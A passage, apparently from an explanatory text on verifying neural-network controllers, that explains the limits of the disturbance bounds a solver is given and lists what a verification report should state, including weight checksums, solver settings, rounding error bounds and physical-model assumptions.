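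The solver cannot check whether the bounds are realistic. Engineers can compare the model's predictions with recordings of the real system and set each bound above the largest difference, but a stronger disturbance may later exceed it. A monitor on the running system can detect when a measured difference exceeds its bound, which means the proof no longer applies.

### What a verification report should state

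- The safety condition in words, along with the exact query files, the region and any excluded ball.
- The file containing the deployed weights, its checksum (a short code that identifies the exact file), and any preprocessing or rounding of the weights.
- The solver's version, options and time limit, the value of δ, and the answer to every query, including those that remained undecided.
- Any relaxation of the original condition, and what this leaves unproved.
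- The estimated margin, the rounding bound E, and how the authors calculated both.
- The number format, software libraries, hardware and batch size in deployment, and whether the rounding bound covers every possible order of addition.
- The source of the error bounds for functions such as tanh.
- Whether a separate checker validated the proof or a second solver confirmed the result, and which libraries the tools share.
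- The equations of the physical system, every simplification, and the bounds on disturbances, constants, sensor errors and delays.
- The measurements that support those bounds, and what the system does if a disturbance exceeds them.
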